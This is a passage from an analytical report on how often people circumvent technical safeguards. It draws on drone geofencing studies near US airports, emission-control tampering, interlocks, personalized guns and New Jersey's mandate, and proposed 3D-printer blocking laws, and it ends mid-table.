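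Over 19 days the receiver produced 258 usable detections of 77 drones. The researchers compared each position with DJI's map:

| Zone | What the firmware did | Detections inside | Share of all 258 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restricted | Blocked flight unless DJI granted an unlock | 0 | 0% |
| Authorization | Blocked flight until the pilot unlocked the zone with a verified account | 2 | 0.8% |
| Enhanced warning | Showed a warning that the pilot had to dismiss | 129 | 50% |
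| Warning | Showed a warning | 227 | 88% |

The zones overlap, so one detection can count in several rows. Wallace and colleagues concluded that geofencing protects an area only if it restricts the flight in some way. That makes sense for careless users. A hobbyist who has already charged the batteries and driven to the park can dismiss a warning with a tap, but will usually go somewhere else if the motors won't start.

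The heights in the same data show a similar pattern. American rules generally keep drones below 400 feet, but DJI's firmware did not enforce that limit, and 47 of the 258 detections (18%) were above it. The firmware did enforce a limit of 1,640 feet, and no drone exceeded it. That alone would be weak evidence that the limit worked, since few people want to fly that high, but the highest drone reached 1,606 feet, just under the limit.

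Drones flew in some dangerous places where DJI only warned pilots. The researchers found a cluster of drone detections directly in line with a runway, 1.4 miles north of Peter O. Knight Airport, a small airfield near downtown Tampa. A plane on a standard approach would be about 387 feet up at that point, and 17 of the detections there were between 300 and 400 feet. Only two detections in the whole study were in a zone with a hard block, so at least 15 of those 17 were in places where the firmware would have let anyone fly.

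### What a count of zero can show

Finding no drones in restricted zones does not mean that the true share is zero. If a share p of flights enter such a zone, the chance that n independent flights include none of them is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this chance to 5% gives the largest share that is still plausible at 95% confidence:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/n

With 258 detections, the upper limit is about 1.2%. But the detections are not independent, because someone who flies from the same garden every evening is detected many times. Counting each of the 77 drones once raises the limit to 3.9%.

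Even these limits describe how many flights or drones were in restricted zones, not what share of attempts to enter one succeeded. The researchers would have recorded the same zero whether the firmware had stopped 20 pilots or nobody had tried. DJI's restricted zones mainly cover runways and the land around them, where few hobbyists would try to fly anyway.

The size of the restricted zones therefore matters a lot when interpreting the absence of detections inside them. Suppose the zones covered 2% of the area and that, without any firmware, pilots would have chosen their locations at random. About five of the 258 detections should then have been inside the zones, and the chance of finding none would be about 0.5%, so the firmware would be the obvious explanation. If the zones covered only 0.5% of the area, the chance of finding none would be 27%, and the result would be very weak evidence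 that the firmware had worked. The researchers did not adjust their counts for the zones' size.

The figures for warnings may include legal flights, because flying in a warning zone is not always illegal. A pilot who reads that there is a heliport nearby, looks around and stays low may have done exactly what the warning was meant to achieve. The receiver also could not count people who read a warning and decided not to fly. Wallace and colleagues wrote that at least half of the operators had acknowledged a warning and flown anyway, but they had counted detections, not people. Their data show that many drones fly near hazards despite the warnings, but not what share of pilots the warnings deter.

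The two detections in authorization zones may not have been circumvention either, because the pilots could have unlocked those zones themselves.

A more serious problem is that the people most likely to defeat a restriction were also the most likely to be missing from the data. The researchers discarded 50 of their 320 detections because they contained no location. Most of the 50 were probably harmless, such as drones briefly switched on indoors. But DJI's no-fly zones do not apply to a drone without a satellite position, so the discarded records could easily have included flights by owners who had blocked the signal to enter a restricted zone.

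An owner could also have altered the broadcast, for instance with the "fake" command that DJI later disabled. AeroScope data are therefore good evidence about ordinary users but not about people who have modified their drones.

### Drones inside blocked zones

Researchers elsewhere did find drones where DJI's firmware should have kept them out. In May 2018, Wallace, Kiernan and colleagues recorded 190 drone flights in 13 days around Daytona Beach International Airport, also in Florida, for their paper *Evaluating Small UAS Near Midair Collision Risk Using AeroScope and ADS-B*. Several drones appeared within one nautical mile of the airport, according to AOPA, an American association of aircraft owners and pilots.

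The firmware may have prevented two of those drones from taking off. If so, they are rare examples of a block stopping a flight. Others flew in a zone that DJI would unlock only for pilots who could document their permission to fly there. Wallace told AOPA that the researchers did not know at that point whether these pilots had an unlock or had found a way around the block.

A much larger dataset comes from Dallas-Fort Worth, one of the world's busiest airports. *Three Case Studies on Small Uncrewed Aerial Systems Near Midair Collisions* (Wallace, Winter and colleagues, 2023) uses data from a receiver on the roof of an airport hotel, which detected 459,549 flights by 28,995 DJI drones from August 2018 to July 2021. The researchers compared the drones' positions with those that aircraft broadcast and found 24 near collisions, in which a drone and an aircraft came within 500 feet of each other.

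Ten of the eleven near collisions that involved airliners happened close to the airport's approach and departure paths, in areas where DJI's flight restrictions were active. The operators must have either obtained an unlock from DJI or bypassed the restrictions, but the researchers could not find out which.

A single drone, a Mavic 2, caused eight of the airliner encounters. In 2020 its operator flew it along the approach to one runway, and it came within 500 feet of all eight planes in 84 minutes. The two remaining encounters in DJI's restricted areas involved at most two more drones. An airport may allow a drone near a runway for a survey or an inspection, but an authorised operator would normally keep well away from arriving planes, so a bypass or the misuse of an unlock seems more likely for the Mavic 2.

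Three drones out of 28,995 is about 0.01%. This is a minimum for the share of drones that entered a blocked area, because the researchers were counting near collisions. A drone that hovered in the same place between two landings would not be among the 24. The maximum, from Tampa, is 3.9%, nearly 400 times as high. If the two cities were similar and the receivers missed no drones, the share of DJI drones that flew in a zone with a hard block would be between these figures. The share that got in by circumvention could be even lower, because some operators may have had unlocks.

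A low circumvention rate can still be dangerous. Even if only one drone owner in 10,000 gets past a block, that owner can endanger eight airliners in an afternoon.

Drones have also flown over other restricted places. *Small Unmanned Aircraft System (sUAS) Traffic Analysis* (2025), a report for the FAA by the university group ASSURE, describes a drone that took off from a fast-food restaurant in Terre Haute, Indiana, and flew over a federal prison and then a county jail. DJI listed prisons among the places where its zones could prohibit flight, but the researchers do not identify the drone's maker.

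In July 2024 the researchers also detected two DJI drones inside a temporary no-fly area the FAA had set up for a VIP's visit to Indianapolis. They suspected that the police were flying one of them, which the rules allowed. They thought the other was less likely to be part of the security operation because it was poorly placed to watch over the site. It is unclear whether DJI had sent this temporary restriction to the drones.

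### Ceilings that the firmware did not enforce

Much higher rates appear in studies of the height limits around American airports. The FAA divides the airspace near an airport into small squares and gives each one a ceiling, from 400 feet at the edges down to zero near the runways. Below the ceiling, a pilot can get almost instant approval to fly through an automated system called LAANC. Researchers have counted flights above these ceilings in several places:

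| Place and dates | Flights in the mapped squares | Above the ceiling | Matched to an approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Daytona Beach, May 2018 | 177 | 38 (21%) | Not attempted |
| Daytona Beach, August to September 2019 | 271 | 93 (34%) | 19 (7%) |
| Columbus, Indiana, November 2023 to November 2024 | 409 | 218 (53%) | 76 (19%) |
| Daytona Beach, February to August 2024 | 335 | 161 (48%) | 179 (53%) |
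| Terre Haute, November 2023 to November 2024 | 376 | 99 (26%) | 121 (32%) |

The 2019 figures come from Wallace, Robbins and colleagues (2020), *Evaluating LAANC Utilization & Compliance for Small Unmanned Aircraft Systems*, and the last three rows come from ASSURE. ASSURE reports 33 matched flights for Columbus, which is probably a misprint for 76. It also reports 333 unmatched flights and a matched share of 19%, and subtracting 333 from the total of 409 leaves 76, or 19%.

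DJI's firmware did not enforce the FAA's ceilings, so these figures are not circumvention rates. A pilot could usually exceed the FAA's ceiling just by continuing to climb. DJI had its own height limits near some runways, but they followed different boundaries. After the first Daytona Beach study, Robbins and Wallace recommended in *Assessing sUAS Operator Flight Behavior & Potential Interference with Aviation Operations* (2019) that geofences include the ceilings and that each LAANC approval become an unlock code. ASSURE does not describe any such enforcement in 2024 either.

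The researchers changed their methods between the three Daytona Beach studies, so the figures may not show that pilots became less careful. In 2018 they used each drone's height when the receiver first detected it, so they would have missed drones that climbed too high later. In 2019 they used the greatest height they detected. In 2024 they used receivers for Remote ID, which also pick up other makes but have a short range. Buildings and trees are more likely to hide low drones than high ones from these receivers, which could make the measured share of high flights too large.

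ASSURE also counted individual Remote ID messages as a measure of how long the drones spent at each height. The share of messages sent from above the ceiling was 72% at Columbus, 89% at Daytona Beach and 38% at Terre Haute. At each site, this was higher than the share of flights above the ceiling. Either the drones above the ceilings stayed in the air longer, or the receivers picked up more of their messages.

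In 2019, 39 of the 93 flights above the ceiling exceeded it by less than 100 feet. Wallace and colleagues thought these unlikely to pose a particularly serious hazard, because most planes have to stay at least 500 feet up except when taking off or landing. The ceiling mattered more around Dallas-Fort Worth, where 20 of the 24 near collisions happened in mapped squares and the drone was above the ceiling in 18 of those 20. The ceiling was zero in 11 of the 20.

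The figures for approvals are even harder to interpret. A flight that doesn't match a LAANC approval may still be legal, because the FAA also grants permission in other ways. Some matches may also be coincidences, because the researchers counted a flight as matched if anyone had an approval for the same square at the same time. The FAA issued 94 approvals at Daytona Beach during the 30 days of the 2019 study, but an average of about 257 a month during ASSURE's study. More approvals make coincidental matches more likely, which could explain part of the rise in matches from 7% to 53%.

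Across ASSURE's three airports, 478 of 1,120 flights (43%) exceeded the ceiling. The project's first annual report, *sUAS Traffic Analysis*, had described drone flights near airports as mostly compliant. That is only just true of these flights, since 57% stayed below the ceiling.

Firmware probably explains much of the difference between this 43% and the 0% in Tampa's restricted zones, but even without firmware the rate in those zones would probably be much lower than 43%. Anyone can recognise a major runway, whereas a pilot has to check a map to learn that the ceiling over a particular car park is 100 feet. A drone can also drift above a ceiling by accident, while hardly anybody takes off from the middle of an airport without meaning to.

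### Before and after January 2025

The best test of whether DJI's blocks were stopping ordinary users would be to remove them and see whether more DJI drones appeared in the formerly blocked zones. DJI began removing them in the United States on 13 January 2025, according to AOPA's *DJI replaces geofences with advisories*.

No published count tests this properly. ASSURE's data end in November 2024, less than two months before the change. Its researchers said the effect was unknown but predicted more flights into protected areas.

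The available figures point in the expected direction, but they are weak. Drone Industry Review (2025), a trade website, reports 411 illegal drone incursions near American airports in the first three months of 2025, about 26% more than the 327 it gives for the same months a year earlier. It attributes the figures to the FAA and industry trackers but doesn't explain how they identified an incursion. If the figures come mainly from sighting reports, they have serious problems.

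Pilots and others sometimes mistake other objects for drones. In 2021, news organisations reported that an airliner leaving Chicago had hit a drone, but the FAA later said it had probably hit a foil balloon. Pilots also miss drones. In one flight test that ASSURE cites, participants spotted only 13.6% of the hovering drones. The number of reports therefore depends on how carefully people look and what they choose to report, as well as on how many drones there are.

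Sighting reports also rose while DJI's blocks were in force. Monthly FAA figures that Wallace and colleagues collected give these totals for the first quarter of each year:

| First quarter | Sighting reports | Change from the year before |
|---|---|---|
| 2015 | 162 | |
| 2016 | 357 | +120% |
| 2017 | 403 | +13% |
| 2018 | 451 | +12% |
| 2019 | 457 | +1% |

Compared with these changes, a 26% rise is large but not extraordinary. Chance alone probably doesn't explain it, because two quarters with the same underlying rate would rarely differ by 84 reports. But reports could have increased without any change to DJI's software if there were more drones or people became more willing to report them.

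Flights over sports and other events were also increasing before DJI stopped geofencing. Commercial UAV News' *Why DJI's Decision to Stop Geofencing Hurts the NFL* cites figures from Dedrone, which sells drone detection and counted more than 12,600 drones in no-fly zones around American events in 2024, 8% more than in 2023. The total depends partly on how many detectors Dedrone has and where they are, but it suggests that temporary restrictions were failing often while DJI's system could still block flights. The drones may have been other makes, the restrictions may not have reached them, or their owners may have bypassed the restrictions.

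A researcher could do much better by running the same receivers before and after the change and counting drones inside the old restricted zones. If DJI drones became more common there and other makes did not, the removal of the blocks would be the most likely reason. The FAA's quarterly *Drone Sightings Near Airports* covers the period since the change, but a pilot who glimpses a drone can rarely tell who made it. The effect may also have been gradual, because drones would have kept their old blocks until their owners installed the update.

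### Trucks, breath tests and driver monitoring

Circumvention can become common when owners benefit from it every day, as it has with diesel pickup trucks. These trucks have filters and other equipment that clean the exhaust, and software that limits the engine if that equipment is missing. Owners who remove the equipment and reprogram the engine can get more power or avoid expensive repairs.

The US Environmental Protection Agency estimated in 2020 that people had removed or disabled the emission controls on more than 550,000 diesel pickups over about ten years, roughly 15% of those originally certified with such controls. The agency based its estimate on evidence from its investigations of companies that made or sold the parts and software used to do this. The estimate would be too low if investigators missed many sellers, and too high if many buyers never installed what they bought.

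The 15% rate for trucks is far above the maximum of 3.9% for drones in Tampa, but the two rates measure different things. An altered truck counts wherever its owner drives it, whereas an altered drone would count in Tampa only if it entered a restricted zone during those 19 days and the receiver recorded its position. The share of DJI drones with altered software could therefore be higher than the share that researchers find over runways. The owners' reasons also differ, because a truck's emission controls affect every journey, while most hobbyists can fly for years without wanting to enter a restricted zone.

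Alcohol ignition interlocks restrict drivers who have a strong reason to get round them. Courts and licensing authorities order people convicted of drink-driving to fit one, and the car won't start until the driver passes a breath test. In 2011, Randy Elder's team reviewed 15 studies and found that drivers with an interlock were typically about 67% less likely to be rearrested for drink-driving than similar offenders without one. The difference disappeared after the devices were removed.

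This measures how well interlocks work, not how often drivers circumvent them. Some of the drivers still arrested may have had a friend blow into the device, and others may have driven a different car. Drivers who accept an interlock may also be more careful than those who avoid getting one. But the return to the old arrest rate suggests the device prevented drink-driving without changing the drivers' habits, as one would expect of a hard block.

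Cars that steer themselves on motorways usually check that the driver is paying attention. In a study the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety published in 2024, 14 volunteers each drove a Tesla for about a month. Its Autopilot system gave them about 3,900 attention warnings in roughly 12,000 miles. Many of the drivers learned to respond quickly enough to avoid the stronger alarms that came next. A driver can do this without watching the road or altering the car, so counting warnings or altered cars would not show how often people defeat the purpose of the check.

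### Personalized guns

No figure exists for how often people circumvent the restrictions on personalized guns in the field. The makers have not disclosed their sales, so the number of guns in use is also unknown. Plore's three attacks show that one model can be defeated, but not how often anyone has done so outside a demonstration.

A useful study would have to measure, among other things, the share of owners who remove or disable the lock. To be 95% confident that this share was below 1%, a researcher would have to inspect about 300 guns chosen at random and find no altered locks. Owners who had altered their guns would probably be the least willing to take part, so the real share could be higher than 1% even if the researcher found none.

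One measure of how often a gun's user lock fails is the share of attempts by unauthorised people in which the gun fires. Shootings usually leave police or hospital records, but an attempt that the lock stops may leave none. A child who pulls the trigger of a locked gun may never tell a parent. Without a count of blocked attempts, a researcher would see only the lock's failures and could not calculate how often it works. A gun that recorded every refusal could provide that count, but only if its owner agreed to share the data and the record distinguished unauthorised users from an owner whose fingerprint was rejected.

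## Gun owners' resistance and New Jersey's mandate

Many gun owners oppose personalized guns because they doubt the guns work well and fear what governments might do with them. They had reason for that fear in 2000, when a gun maker agreed with the US government to develop the technology, and again in 2002, when New Jersey passed a law that could have made it compulsory.

### The Smith & Wesson boycott

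In March 2000, Smith & Wesson, one of the largest American handgun makers, signed an agreement with the Clinton administration. Dozens of cities and counties were suing gun makers over the costs of gun violence, and federal officials had threatened to sue too. To escape these suits, the company promised to spend 2% of its revenue on personalized technology and to build it into new models within three years. It also promised to supply only shops that followed a code of conduct, which covered other makers' guns as well as its own.

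The National Rifle Association (NRA) accused the company of surrender, and many owners and dealers stopped buying from it. Sales fell by about 40%, according to a commonly repeated figure. In 2001 the company's British owner, Tomkins, sold it for $15 million plus debts, having paid about $112 million in 1987. The new owners did not carry out the agreement, and the Bush administration did not enforce it.

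The boycott is imperfect evidence of what buyers thought of personalized guns, because the dealers' code also angered people and the lawsuits had already made gun companies less attractive to investors. But other makers could see that they might lose their customers if they cooperated with the government on this technology.

### New Jersey's countdown

New Jersey passed its Childproof Handgun Law two years later. One of its sponsors, state senator Loretta Weinberg, wanted to create a market that the gun industry seemed unwilling to create, and compared the law to requirements for seatbelts and airbags. Once a personalized handgun was available anywhere in the United States, New Jersey's dealers would have 30 months to stop selling any other kind, according to MPR News' *A New Jersey law that's kept smart guns off shelves nationwide*.

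According to Giffords, a gun control group, the countdown could begin only after the state's attorney general found that a gun on sale met the legal definition of a personalized handgun. But a gun shop in Texas could still start the process that would end ordinary handgun sales in New Jersey by offering such a gun for sale.

This gave opponents a reason to stop the first sale, wherever it was, and gave gun makers who disliked the law a reason not to make any gun that qualified. Bryan Miller, who led the campaign for the law, told WHYY's *A Jersey mystery* that gun companies knew how to make these guns but had refused to. Scott Bach of the state's NRA affiliate replied that the technology did not exist yet.

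In 2014 a shop in California and another in Maryland announced they would stock the Armatix iP1, the German pistol that works with a watch. Andy Raymond, co-owner of the Maryland shop, hoped to sell it to people who had kept guns out of the house because of their children. Both shops received many angry calls and messages, Raymond reported several death threats, and both shops dropped their plans.

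Weinberg admitted that year that the law had done the "exact opposite of what we really intended". She offered to repeal the mandate if the NRA publicly agreed not to obstruct the technology, but said she got no reply.

That winter, the attorney general ruled that the iP1 did not qualify. According to NRA-ILA's *Attorney General Issues Report that Smart Gun Law is Not Triggered* (2014), anyone within ten inches of the watch could fire the gun, whether or not the owner had authorised them. The NRA's lobbyists welcomed the decision. The shops had therefore faced threats over a gun that would not have started the mandate's countdown, although nobody could have been sure of that in the spring.

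### The 2019 law and its empty roster

New Jersey never enforced the mandate and replaced it in July 2019. Dealers may now sell ordinary handguns indefinitely, but once a state commission approves a personalized one, every shop must offer at least one approved model. Shops would have 60 days to put one on display, with a sign explaining the features that traditional handguns lack. A shop that sold its last one would have 21 days to order another. The penalties are a fine of up to $500 for a first offence, up to $1,000 for a second and a six-month licence suspension after that.

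This is a much lighter burden than the old law imposed. At current prices, a shop could comply by carrying one gun that costs about $1,000. NRA-ILA (2023) still objected that the state would force dealers to carry and advertise the product.

The commission has moved slowly. The law called for its members to be appointed within six months of the law taking effect, but the governor announced the four public members only in April 2021 (Governor of New Jersey, *Governor Murphy Announces Appointments to Personalized Handgun Authorization Commission*, 2021). The members began meeting in 2022 and adopted nine criteria in June 2023. Under the Personalized Handgun Authorization Commission's *Performance Standards and Qualifying Criteria Resolution* (2023), an approved gun must be "reasonably resistant" to being fired by an unauthorised person, and its personalized technology must be permanent and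 not easy to deactivate.

None of the nine criteria limits how often a gun may fail to fire for its owner, the failure that worries gun owners most. The law required the commission to include any reliability standards that the industry generally uses, but the only one it found covers guns that are dropped or mishandled. The commission could still set a limit in its test methods, which it had not yet designed when the New Jersey Office of the Attorney General's *Commission establishes key benchmarks for personalized ‘smart’ handguns* (2023) announced the criteria.

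Biofire will not submit its pistol, which seemed the obvious first candidate for the roster. "There is not a world where Biofire will be applying for inclusion," Kai Kloepfer, its founder, told The Trace, a news site that covers gun violence, in May 2023. He argued that forcing shops to stock the gun would turn them against it. At the time it was unclear whether the commission could list a gun without an application. A month later, the ninth criterion required either an application from the maker or its authorised distributor or dealer, or the consent of one of them. Any maker that controls its own distribution can therefore keep its gun off the roster.

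Biofire does not object to state approval in general. Maryland and California have approved its pistol, and the Massachusetts Executive Office of Public Safety and Security's *Approved Firearms Roster* (2026) also lists it, in an entry dated February 2025. Approval in those states allows shops to sell a gun, but in New Jersey it would also require them to sell it.

New Jersey's roster was probably still empty in mid-2026. Giffords' undated summary of the law describes the first listing as a future event, and Maryland's July 2026 market review mentions no approval in New Jersey. Free State Firearms and Lodestar could apply, but the Sentry might fail for the same reason as the iP1, because anyone wearing its ring can fire it.

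### What owners object to

Three surveys were designed to measure how many people would buy a personalized gun. The National Shooting Sports Foundation (NSSF), the gun industry's trade group, commissioned a national poll in 2013. Julia Wolfson and colleagues published a larger academic survey, *The US Public's Preference for Safer Guns*, in 2016. Cassandra Crifasi and colleagues surveyed only gun owners for *Desirability of Personalized Guns Among Current Gun Owners* (2019).

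| Survey | Sample | What it asked | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| NSSF, October 2013 | About 1,200 Americans | How likely they were to buy a gun with smart gun technology | 14% very or somewhat likely |
| Wolfson and colleagues, January 2015 | 3,949 adults | Whether, if buying a new handgun, they would be willing to consider a smart or "childproof" one | 59% willing; about 40% of gun owners |
| Crifasi and colleagues, March 2016 | 1,444 gun owners | How likely they were to buy a personalized gun | 18% likely, including 5% very likely |

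The samples are too large for chance to explain the gap between 40% and 18% of owners, but the wording of the questions probably explains much of it. Wolfson's team asked people whether they would consider a "childproof" handgun if they were buying a handgun, and saying yes commits them to very little. "Childproof" is also an attractive word, since few people want a gun that a child can fire. Crifasi's question is closer to a real purchase, so 18% is the better guide to demand among owners. Even that is probably too high, because people often don't buy what they tell a pollster they will.

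All three surveys also came before any of the current guns went on sale, so respondents were judging an idea. Without sales figures, nobody can check whether their answers match what people buy.

Reliability is the most common objection. In the NSSF poll, 74% of respondents thought such guns would not be reliable, and about 70% of the owners in Crifasi's survey worried that the technology would not work when needed. The limited evidence gives some support to this concern. The New Jersey Institute of Technology told WHYY that its grip-sensing prototype recognised users more than 99% of the time, but a gun that failed one time in 100 would malfunction 20 times as often as the National Institute of Justice allows for a police pistol.

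Bach asked what would happen if the owner's spouse needed the gun, or if an attacker injured the hand that unlocks it. An owner can prepare for both by enrolling the spouse and both hands in advance. But nobody can enrol a neighbour in the middle of a break-in, and the neighbour could fire an ordinary pistol.

Gun owners' resistance overlaps with distrust of electronics. Lawrence Keane of the NSSF told MPR News that every design then in development depended on batteries and other electronics that can fail. A published failure rate might persuade people who worry about reliability, but not those who think a gun should have no electronics. The surveys do not separate the two groups. Donald Sebastian, who oversaw the New Jersey research, expected owners' doubts to fade once police and soldiers had used the guns. By mid-2026, the only police agency known to use one was the Texas sheriff's office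 with the Sentry.

The 2002 law exempted the police, so opponents asked why the public should have to rely on a gun that officers did not.

Respondents to the NSSF's poll opposed, by about 70% to 17%, a government requirement that all guns use the technology. Yet 79% of gun owners in Crifasi's survey thought dealers should sell both personalized and traditional guns, so most owners do not seem to mind other people having the choice. Under New Jersey's first law, however, selling both kinds in one shop could have ended that choice in every shop in the state, so the people who called Raymond's shop were defending ordinary guns as much as attacking the iP1.

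Many of the owners in Crifasi's survey also worried about cost. The cheapest personalized gun sells for $995, while a common 9mm pistol costs roughly $500 to $600. The Maryland Handgun Roster Board adds that each personalized model suits only a narrow use. It says the Biofire might work for home defence but not for hunting, police work or carrying outside the home. An owner who wants a gun for several purposes may have to buy a second one, which raises the total cost and puts another gun in the house.

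### How many deaths personalized guns could prevent

Supporters' public-health case for personalized guns mainly concerns children who find guns, teenagers who use a parent's gun for suicide, and people shot with stolen weapons. The lock best addresses the first of these problems. According to a study in *Injury Epidemiology* that New Jersey's attorney general cites, most children who die in accidental shootings were playing with the gun. In more than 90% of those cases, someone had left it loaded and unlocked. A safe would have prevented many of these deaths, but an owner has to remember to use it, while a personalized gun locks itself.

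Jon Vernick and colleagues made the best-known estimate in 2003. They examined 117 deaths in Maryland and Milwaukee County, Wisconsin, from 1991 to 1998, all either unintentional or of undetermined intent, and judged whether a safety device would have prevented each one. They concluded that personalized guns would have prevented 37% of the deaths, and that adding two other devices would have raised the share to 44%. Those devices were an indicator that shows when a gun is loaded and a catch that stops it firing without its magazine.

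Applied to the whole country, the 44% came to 442 deaths in 2000, which implies a total of about 1,000 deaths of this kind. Personalized guns alone would then have prevented about 370. This assumes that every gun in the United States had the lock, that it always worked and that nobody removed it. A simple adjustment for adoption is:

deaths prevented = D × p × s

where D is the number of deaths, p is the share that the lock would prevent and s is the share of guns that have it. If s were 5%, the proportion of Crifasi's owners who were very likely to buy, the result would be about 19 deaths a year. It could be lower still, because people who pay extra for a safer gun may already store their guns carefully.

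Preventing suicides could save far more lives. The Trace puts firearm suicides at roughly 25,000 a year, so preventing even 2% of them would save 500 people a year. A lock could plausibly stop a teenager from using a parent's gun, but it wouldn't stop owners from using their own, as most adults who die by gun suicide do. Miller has argued that personalized guns would save thousands of lives by making suicide harder and by making stolen or trafficked guns worthless to buyers. But stolen guns would be worthless only if the lock could withstand a thief with time and tools, and Plore's $15 attack on the iP1 is a reason to doubt that.

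Miller also thought the technology might have stopped the gunman who used guns kept at home to kill 26 people at Sandy Hook Elementary School in 2012. But the gunman killed them with a rifle, and New Jersey's law covered only handguns.

Personalized guns could also do more harm than good if they attract new owners. In Wolfson's survey, people without guns were more willing than owners to consider a personalized one, and they were the customers Raymond had in mind. The Violence Policy Center, a gun control group, has opposed the technology for this reason. Someone who buys a first gun because it is childproof now has a gun to use in a suicidal crisis, even if children can't fire it. Vernick's estimate excludes this risk because it holds the number of guns constant.

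### Whether the mandate delayed the technology

Critics and supporters of the 2002 law both came to believe that it had held back personalized guns. In July 2026 the Maryland board, which has reported on the technology every year since the early 2000s, found evidence for this in the timing. The board had little or nothing to report for several years, and notable changes came only in the past few years, "roughly corresponding" to the end of New Jersey's mandate.

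The board's members have very different views on guns. They include Crifasi and representatives of both the NRA and a group that campaigns against handgun violence. They adopted the report unanimously, according to the board's minutes (Maryland Handgun Roster Board, 2026). However, the board did no independent analysis, and it took up the question after Biofire told it, unprompted, that mandates were harmful. Biofire gains from that argument because it needs the goodwill of gun shops and owners.

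The appearance of new guns around 2023 is weak evidence that New Jersey's law had held them back, because other things changed in the same years. Fingerprint readers became common in phones from 2013 and infrared face recognition from 2017, so a start-up could use sensors that had become small, cheap and fast. Reuters reported in 2023 that investors had put about $30 million into Biofire. Earlier developers had relied heavily on federal grants, and the New Jersey institute's money had run out. Any of these changes could have produced the new guns even if New Jersey had kept its law.

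Other facts don't fit the idea that the mandate was the main obstacle:

- Smith & Wesson's customers revolted two years before New Jersey passed the law, so a company had reason to fear a boycott without it.
- The prototypes from Colt and FN performed badly for technical reasons.
- Kloepfer began his project after the Aurora shooting in 2012, while the mandate was in force.
- Seven years after the repeal, no major gun maker has announced plans for a personalized gun.

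The last point suggests weak demand. A large company that expected 18% of gun owners to buy would probably want a share of that market. But it might hold back for fear that a successful product would lead another state to pass a mandate. This is one way the 2002 law could still be causing delay after its repeal.

The evidence that the law obstructed sales is much stronger. In 2014 two shops were ready to sell the iP1, opponents objected because of New Jersey's law, and both shops withdrew within weeks. Keane said at the time that the NSSF opposed the mandate but not the technology. Without the law, the iP1 would probably have reached a few American shops. It is less certain that this would have led to better guns, given how easily Plore defeated the iP1's lock.

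The 2002 law also worked differently from a seatbelt law, which was Weinberg's comparison. A seatbelt law sets a date after which car makers can't sell cars without seatbelts. The 2002 mandate would begin only when the first product appeared, so gun makers who did nothing could go on selling ordinary guns indefinitely.

### Laws requiring 3D printers to refuse gun parts

State legislators have since proposed requiring 3D printers to compare each design with known gun parts and block any match. A 3D printer builds an object layer by layer from a digital design, and some people use one to make guns, or parts that turn a pistol into a machine gun. These guns have no serial number, and making one requires no background check.

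| State | Status | What the measure does |
|---|---|---|
| New York | Signed 27 May 2026 | Requires blocking technology if a working group finds it feasible |
| California | Signed 26 September 2026 | Requires it if an industry standard shows that it is feasible |
| Washington | Died 12 March 2026 | Would have required it from July 2027 |
| Colorado | Signed 4 May 2026 | Bans printing guns and certain parts, but leaves printers alone |

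BillTrack50 (2026) records the end of the Washington bill, and Everytown's *Governor Polis Signs HB 1144 Into Law* (2026) describes Colorado's law. Kiowa County Press's *More states restrict 3D-printed firearms* reports that Maine, New Jersey, Virginia and Washington also tightened their rules on printed or untraceable guns in 2026, and that a proposal in Minnesota failed.

New York put its rule in a budget bill, LegiScan's *NY S09005* (2026). Under Public.Law's *N.Y. Executive Law Section 837-AA*, a working group has a year from its first meeting to recommend standards, including safeguards against circumvention. If the group decides that blocking is not technically feasible, the state need not issue any rules until the group decides otherwise. The law also covers machines that cut a part out of a block of material, and it lets the state build a library of gun designs for printer makers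 to test against. No printer would have to comply before 2029, according to ABC News' *Some people are making guns with 3D printers* (2026).

California's bill was stricter at first. The June version would have banned the sale of 3D printers without blocking technology from December 2029, and made it a crime to disable that technology in order to make guns (California Senate Committee on Public Safety, *AB 2047*, 2026). In August, legislators replaced the fixed dates with a timetable that depends on ASTM International, a private standards body (Fabbaloo, *California's AB 2047 3D Printer Bill Is Weakened*). The final text creates no new crime for owners, although printing a gun without a licence was already illegal in the state (GovBuddy, *AB 2047*, 2026). The governor signed it as part of a package of gun bills (Governor of California, *Governor Newsom signs new bills to further prevent gun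 violence*, 2026).

Starting in July 2027, California's justice department must now check every quarter whether ASTM has published a standard. If ASTM publishes one and it shows that blocking is feasible, the department has two years to issue guidance, and the ban on other printers begins a year after that. If ASTM has not published one by July 2029, the department can stop checking.

Stevenson (2026), in *California Enacts 3D Printing Law With Standards Requirement*, argues that no such standard can ever exist, so the law is "effectively neutered". That may be too confident, because Senate staff had information that ASTM would publish relevant standards a few months before September 2028. On that schedule, the ban could begin as late as mid-2031. But California has again tied a mandate to an event that its opponents may be able to prevent. ASTM works by consensus, and printer makers who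 take part would have little reason to hurry.

Experts disagree about whether blocking can work. Physna, a company that sells software for comparing shapes, told ABC News that the technology is ready to use. Bill Decker of the Association of 3D Printing said "it's not going to work" because criminals will alter their designs or print elsewhere, although his association supports both states' measures. A coalition of technology and civil rights groups told the California Senate that a person could also print a harmless-looking piece and reshape it afterwards, modify the printer, or build a printer from common components.

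A printer's blocking software also has to infer an object's purpose from its shape, which is an even less reliable guide than a drone's position. Stevenson gives the example of a model hand drill, which looks somewhat like a gun. As an illustration, suppose that 10 of every million print jobs are gun parts, and that the software catches 90% of them but wrongly blocks 0.5% of everything else. It would stop nine gun parts and about 5,000 harmless objects. Making the software less strict would block fewer harmless objects but also make gun parts easier to disguise.

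The police chiefs who supported California's bill argued that it is better to prevent a gun from being made than to prosecute somebody after a shooting. The size of the problem is uncertain. Everytown counted a 1,000% rise in recoveries of 3D-printed guns between 2020 and 2024. But California's police recovered 23% fewer untraceable guns of all kinds in 2023 than in 2021, after a peak of nearly 11,000. The total number of untraceable guns may therefore be falling while the share that are printed grows.

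The coalition's other main objection is privacy. It argued that printers lack the computing power to run the comparison, so owners would have to send every design to the manufacturer, including designs for medical devices or protest equipment. A manufacturer could then use the same system to block designs for other reasons, such as a patent claim, or to tie customers to its own software. The NRA's lobbyists, the American Civil Liberties Union's California branch and the repair company iFixit joined in opposing the bill because of that prospect.

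## Drone law and DJI's decision to stop blocking flights

In 2015, after drones came close to planes at New York's Kennedy Airport, Senator Chuck Schumer introduced a bill to require geofencing in every drone sold in the United States. The bill stalled. Fortune (2015) suggested that this might not matter, because the drone industry seemed ready to deal with the problem itself. DJI did so for almost ten years, using geofencing that no American law required. During that time, geofencing was the safeguard most likely to stop a careless American from taking off beside a runway.

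### What four governments require

Other governments did write rules for drones near restricted airspace, but the rules differ on whether a drone must block the flight, warn the pilot or identify itself.

| Place | What the drone must do | Who supplies the map | In practice |
|---|---|---|---|
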